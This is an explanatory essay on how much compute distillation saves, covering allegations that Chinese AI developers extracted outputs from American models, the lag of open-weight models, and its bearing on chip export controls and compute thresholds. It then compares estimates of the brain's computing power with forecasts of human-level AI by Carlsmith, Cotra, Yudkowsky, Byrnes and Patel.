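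DeepSeek's student models show how little compute distillation can take, although DeepSeek distilled them from its own model, R1, not a competitor's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts their training data at about 4 billion tokens. One training pass through that data takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, or roughly three weeks on a single H100. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

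But the student started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. If that model was trained on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter version, its pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as all of R1's training. Distillation replaced most of the post-training but almost none of the pre-training. Developers can download a base model for free, but those that want to compete with the leaders will probably need a better one.

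### The accusations and the replies

In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, mainly to copy its skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. By September, Anthropic had also named Alibaba and Xiaomi, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

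The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

All of these totals except DeepSeek's are far larger than the 4 billion tokens used to train R1's student models. The totals could easily be several times too high, because nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges were or how much of the text was used for training.

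On September 30, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times asked Alibaba about Anthropic's claims in June but had not received a response. The newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier American accusations, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades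 AI theft accusations*.

The US government sides with the American companies. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as claiming that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a White House memorandum in April had distinguished more carefully between these campaigns and ordinary distillation, which it recognized as having a legitimate role.

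A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distilling American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. It also reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting with the US Commerce Department. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

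The Reuters review is good evidence that the practice is common, because it doesn't depend on a competitor's claims. It is weaker evidence about the best Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has independently published the server logs or training data that would confirm their claims. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges shows how much the developers wanted Claude's outputs but doesn't measure how much those outputs improved their models.

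### How much the copying is worth

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's essay therefore tries to quantify the effect by considering whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

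Its evidence for distillation is patchy, as it acknowledges. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but on the science questions of GPQA the compute saving was only severalfold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But a developer that distils its own model can use soft targets (the model's full output probabilities), so the mini models may overstate what an outsider can achieve.

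Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. It doubts that the other ways of catching up help much more. Developers with little compute can rarely invent more than companies that run more experiments, and although they can copy published ideas, so can the leaders. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use a large share of their compute for experiments, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed.

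In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that DeepSeek used Claude too little for it to have more than a negligible effect on its next model, while Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude much more broadly. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected over a third as much text as it used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, so it isn't obvious from the volume alone that the effect was negligible. But those smaller models started with little training in reasoning, and a company that already has a strong reasoning model has less to gain from the same amount of text.

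Lambert also points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. That fits the imitation models of 2023, which picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. The best counterexample is the models distilled from R1, which improved greatly from text alone. But that text included R1's full reasoning, and closed companies try to hide their models' reasoning.

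RAND, an American policy research organization, argues in *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) that technical defenses are unlikely to remove developers' incentive to distill, even if they raise the cost of distillation or make the resulting models substantially worse. Recent reports fit this argument. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. Anonymous sources then told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK, but nobody has confirmed this.

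### What the lag of open-weight models implies

Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies with relatively little compute, so how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models roughly indicates how well such companies keep up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January on its Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months, but the difference is too small to call a trend.

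The lag looks longer on other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at 6–7 months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about 7 months for judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which developers can't train for. IAPS reports that the British government puts the lag of Chinese open-weight models at about eight months and thinks distillation probably helps them. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months for its V4 model.

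A rough calculation shows why the difference between four months and eight matters. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows 5× a year and better methods cut the compute needed by another 3× a year, so effective compute grows 15× a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be about ten months behind, because effective compute grows roughly tenfold in that time (15^(10.2/12) ≈ 10).

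| Actual lag | Gap in effective compute | Extra efficiency the follower needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2.5× | 4.1× |
| 7 months | 4.9× | 2.1× |
| 10 months | 10× | None |

If followers are four months behind, they must be getting about four times as much out of their compute as the leaders do, which is close to Epoch AI's guess at the advantage distillation gives. If they are seven months behind, they need only a twofold advantage. Either advantage could be smaller if methods improve faster than 3× a year. The tenfold gap in compute is also uncertain, because it comes from total spending on compute, and the gap in training compute may be smaller.

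The calculation doesn't show whether the extra efficiency comes from distillation, clever engineering, the ordinary spread of ideas, or some other source. Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding in particular, where developers have plenty of public code and can check automatically whether a program works, neither of which requires another company's model.

### Copying or skill?

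Followers can trail the leaders by a constant lag whether they copy or work independently. If they depend on copying, they trail by the time it takes to collect each new leading model's outputs, train on them and release the result, and that delay needn't change as models improve. If they work independently with a steady fraction of the leaders' compute, they reach each level of effective compute a fixed time later. Epoch AI favors a version of this second explanation, suggesting that the lag has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap has too.

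The two explanations imply different outcomes if followers lose access to the teacher. Suppose the leading companies kept their best models private for a year while everyone's compute kept growing as before. Independent developers would stay about as far behind as they are now, measured from when the leaders finished each model, but developers that depended on copying would fall further behind, at least in abilities that no available teacher had.

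Anthropic's new safeguards could have provided a small version of this test, unless the developers switched to another teacher model. Any effect would also take several months to appear in released models.

A widening compute gap would also test whether followers keep up by copying the leaders' models. If the leaders' compute advantage grew from 10-fold to 30-fold, followers that don't copy should fall about five months further behind at the growth rates above. If the lag stayed at four months while followers still had access to the leaders' models, copying would become a more likely explanation, though unusually good research could also keep it there. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed an estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, but one site can't show the gap between two countries.

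The cleanest experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one with a competitor's outputs and one without. It could be fairly cheap, since the copying stage takes little compute. But a developer accused of copying would have little reason to publish the result unless it showed no difference between the two.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and said on November 16 that it would tighten the restrictions. Reuters suggests that distillation could undercut them, but Anthropic, which supports the restrictions, argues that distillation at scale itself needs advanced chips.

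Anthropic's argument is weak for the copying stage. A developer with one H100 for three weeks can repeat DeepSeek's training of its 32-billion-parameter student. Even training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on 1.5 trillion tokens would take only about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of R1's training compute. The argument is much stronger for the rest of a developer's work, including pre-training, experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

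DeepSeek's V4 suggests that chips still limit Chinese developers. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek released it late because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips, then went back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger attributed V4's lack of image processing to shortages of computing power and cash.

So distillation probably makes chip controls less effective but not useless. If it accounted for the whole fourfold advantage in the calculation, a tenfold shortage of chips would hold a follower back about as much as a 2.5-fold shortage would without distillation. Chip controls also don't stop a foreign developer from using an American model's answers, so a government that wants to preserve a longer lead would also have to restrict access to the models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) recommended measures such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse,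 which also help against other threats. She also warned companies against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI's o1 would be covered, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. R1, which came out a few months later with similar reasoning ability on some tests, would fall below the threshold at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1's 32-billion-parameter student would too, since distillation added less than a thousandth to the compute used for its base model.

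A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's. But then a tiny model that only sorts emails would count as a frontier model if it had learned from a large teacher's answers. The rule would also be hard to enforce when the developer hides which teachers it used, or when a teacher's owner hasn't published how much compute was used to train it.

A compute threshold still works fairly well for finding the first model with a dangerous ability, as long as that model takes a lot of compute to train, but it works less well for finding distilled copies. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the falling cost of reproducing an ability steadily increases the number of people with a reason to acquire it. Anthropic says that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Regulators therefore have a good reason to test smaller models,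 whatever their training compute, for any dangerous ability that has already appeared in a larger one.

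## How little compute human-level ability might need

With current methods, reaching a new ability for the first time takes a lot of compute, but other methods might need much less. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people learn to speak, reason and drive from far less data than AI systems use.

### How much computation a brain does

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can. Its main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

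Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. The range is wide because neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron matter. For example, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if the retina only detects edges and motion, but 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ if the estimate is based on neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals.

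The table compares these figures with Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds.

| Brain's FLOP per second | H100s at peak speed | FLOP in 18 years | Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 18,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 175 times less |
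| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times less |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 5.7 × 10²⁹ | 5,700 times more |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then by age 18 it has done about as much computation as it took to train Chinchilla. That much computation would cost about $600,000 at MIT FutureTech's price for rented chips. But if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second or more, today's largest training runs don't use much more computation than a brain does in 18 years, and may use less.

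Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. He warns that building a computer fast enough to run a human-level system is much easier than creating the system. For example, training Chinchilla took roughly as much compute as a human brain uses during childhood, but the model still can't do most of what an 18-year-old can.

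### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Carlsmith's work, used estimates of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report on when to expect transformative AI. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and how fast the compute that developers could afford would grow. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when developers can buy as much compute as the training requires.

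Cotra based the required compute on several "biological anchors". Some assume a neural network about as large as the brain, and multiply its size by the number of examples it would need. This number depends heavily on whether the network gets feedback every few seconds or only after months or years. The most extreme anchor adds up the computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

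Suppose training takes 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods and a developer can afford only 10²⁷. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years. At 2.5 years per halving, better methods alone would take 25 years to close this thousandfold gap. If the requirement fell 3× a year, they would take just over six years.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander blames most of the forecast's error on this assumption. Effective compute grew about 3.6× a year in Cotra's model, but the real rate was about 10.7×. She had started from Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers and lowered it, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for an ability that no model has yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Putting the newer growth rates into a later version of the model moves the forecast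 to 2030.

So the framework may have been better than the forecast, though it's too early to know whether 2030 is right. The observed growth rate is also uncertain, because it relies on an estimate that better methods cut compute needs by a factor of about three each year.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the amount of compute human-level AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, and that nobody can plot that knowledge on a graph. The brain shows only how much computation evolution's design uses. He compares Cotra's reasoning to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because that is what a brain uses. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

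He points to an earlier prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that failed. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a brain does 10¹³ operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010, and expected human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but human-level AI didn't arrive.

Yudkowsky also argues that the slow, steady rate of improvement Cotra assumes implies that pre-transformer methods could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. He doubts this, and later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him. Their LSTMs needed about 25 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a level well below GPT-2's, and the transformer architecture accounted for most of that gap.

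He is confident that the minimum is below what the brain uses. Even a fast neuron usually fires no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another, and some tasks take much less compute when done that way. This is a good reason to expect a lower minimum, but it doesn't show how much lower.

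In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that Cotra's framework is more useful for setting a rough upper limit than for predicting an exact date. He argued that once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one. New methods would bring the date forward, but the calculation would still be useful.

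This is a good reply if the compute-heavy route works at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain to stall at about GPT-4's level. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, but reinforcement learning for reasoning contributed a lot, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction. Alexander finds that no new method had overturned the framework by 2026 and that progress had mostly been smooth and measurable. He also credits Yudkowsky with expecting human-level AI much sooner than the 2050s.

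Karnofsky's reply is consistent with Yudkowsky's point about the minimum. A working method that uses a lot of compute sets an upper limit on how much is required, but the best possible method could still need a thousandth or a millionth as much.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who credits distillation with most of the fall in running costs, expects a much larger fall from a new kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that human-level AI will need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what language models used in 2022.

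Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. He believes it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout and starts out untrained. Its design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be very complicated. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, which evolution hadn't prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that researchers haven't found, and that language models don't have it.

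Byrnes explains the low compute figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's method but assumes at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and 1 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He considers even this generous, because imitating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop takes vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

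At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 18 years of learning takes 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of Chinchilla's training compute. A single card running at that speed would need 18 years. A thousand cards could do it in about a week, but only if the learning could be split among them, which may not be possible if each skill builds on earlier ones.

The cortex is strong evidence that much better learning algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that one would run on a gaming card. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, so the figure depends on his own view of what neurons compute. He also says that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, and that he has no great explanation for this.

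One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that people rarely miss very profitable ideas for long, but says they sometimes do, and gives wheels on suitcases as one example. Researchers have studied the cortex for decades without finding this algorithm, though, so it may be simple and still very hard to find.

### How much less data people need

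*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times what a person takes in, and 200 trillion is a million times.

Patel rejects the common objection that evolution already did the human equivalent of pre-training, because he thinks the genome is too small to hold the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome actually holds less than 1 gigabyte, since each of its 3 billion letters has only four possible values, and this strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution found something more like good training settings and good goals for learning, and that each person still has to learn the rest.

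This limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much searching it took to find that information. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter fits in one sentence, but Chinchilla's developers trained over 400 models to discover it. Similarly, evolution already did the search for the brain's design, so a child only has to do the training. The compute used in a childhood is therefore comparable to that of one training run, not to all the compute a developer uses for research. AI researchers needn't repeat evolution's blind search, but they have to find an equally good design.

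Evolution also doesn't explain why models still need so much practice after pre-training. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model can attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

Others object that children also learn from what they see and hear. Patel estimates that counting this input would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so it can't be essential.

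Size might explain some of the difference, because larger models need less data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel roughly estimates that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters. He calculates from the original Chinchilla formula that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. With the refitted constants, the reduction is about sevenfold, and a model with unlimited parameters would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, nearly 1,000 times as many as a person gets. Language models also learn about many more subjects than any one person does, so part of the gap reflects how much they know.

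A method could learn from as little data as a human does and still need a lot of compute to run. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each token of language a child takes in. Chinchilla's training took 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, nearly 7,000 times less, though much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language.

### Why distillation might not get there

The brain is evidence that some method can reach human-level ability with little compute, but not that distilling today's models will. The brain's advantage is in how it learns. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to Patel. Distillation copies a teacher's behavior, so it can't give a student model the ability to learn that quickly if the teacher lacks it.

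If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as Patel's leading model, so it is a poor example of a small network keeping a large one's abilities. Byrnes argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would fit in 28 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each. But that is room for what one person knows, and a leading model holds far more knowledge.

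The brain is more relevant to the claim that compute limited AI progress. Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, could have done 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in under three years at a quarter of its peak speed. If that is enough to train a human-level system, then the world already had the hardware for one in 2012, the year of AlexNet, but lacked the method. Finding the method might still have taken far more compute than using it. Similarly, developers with much faster machines wrote the chess programs that could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop.

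Nobody can say when researchers will find a brain-like method. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows. Cotra's framework doesn't help much in predicting when somebody will think of a method that needs little compute, because it estimates when a method that needs a lot of compute will become affordable.
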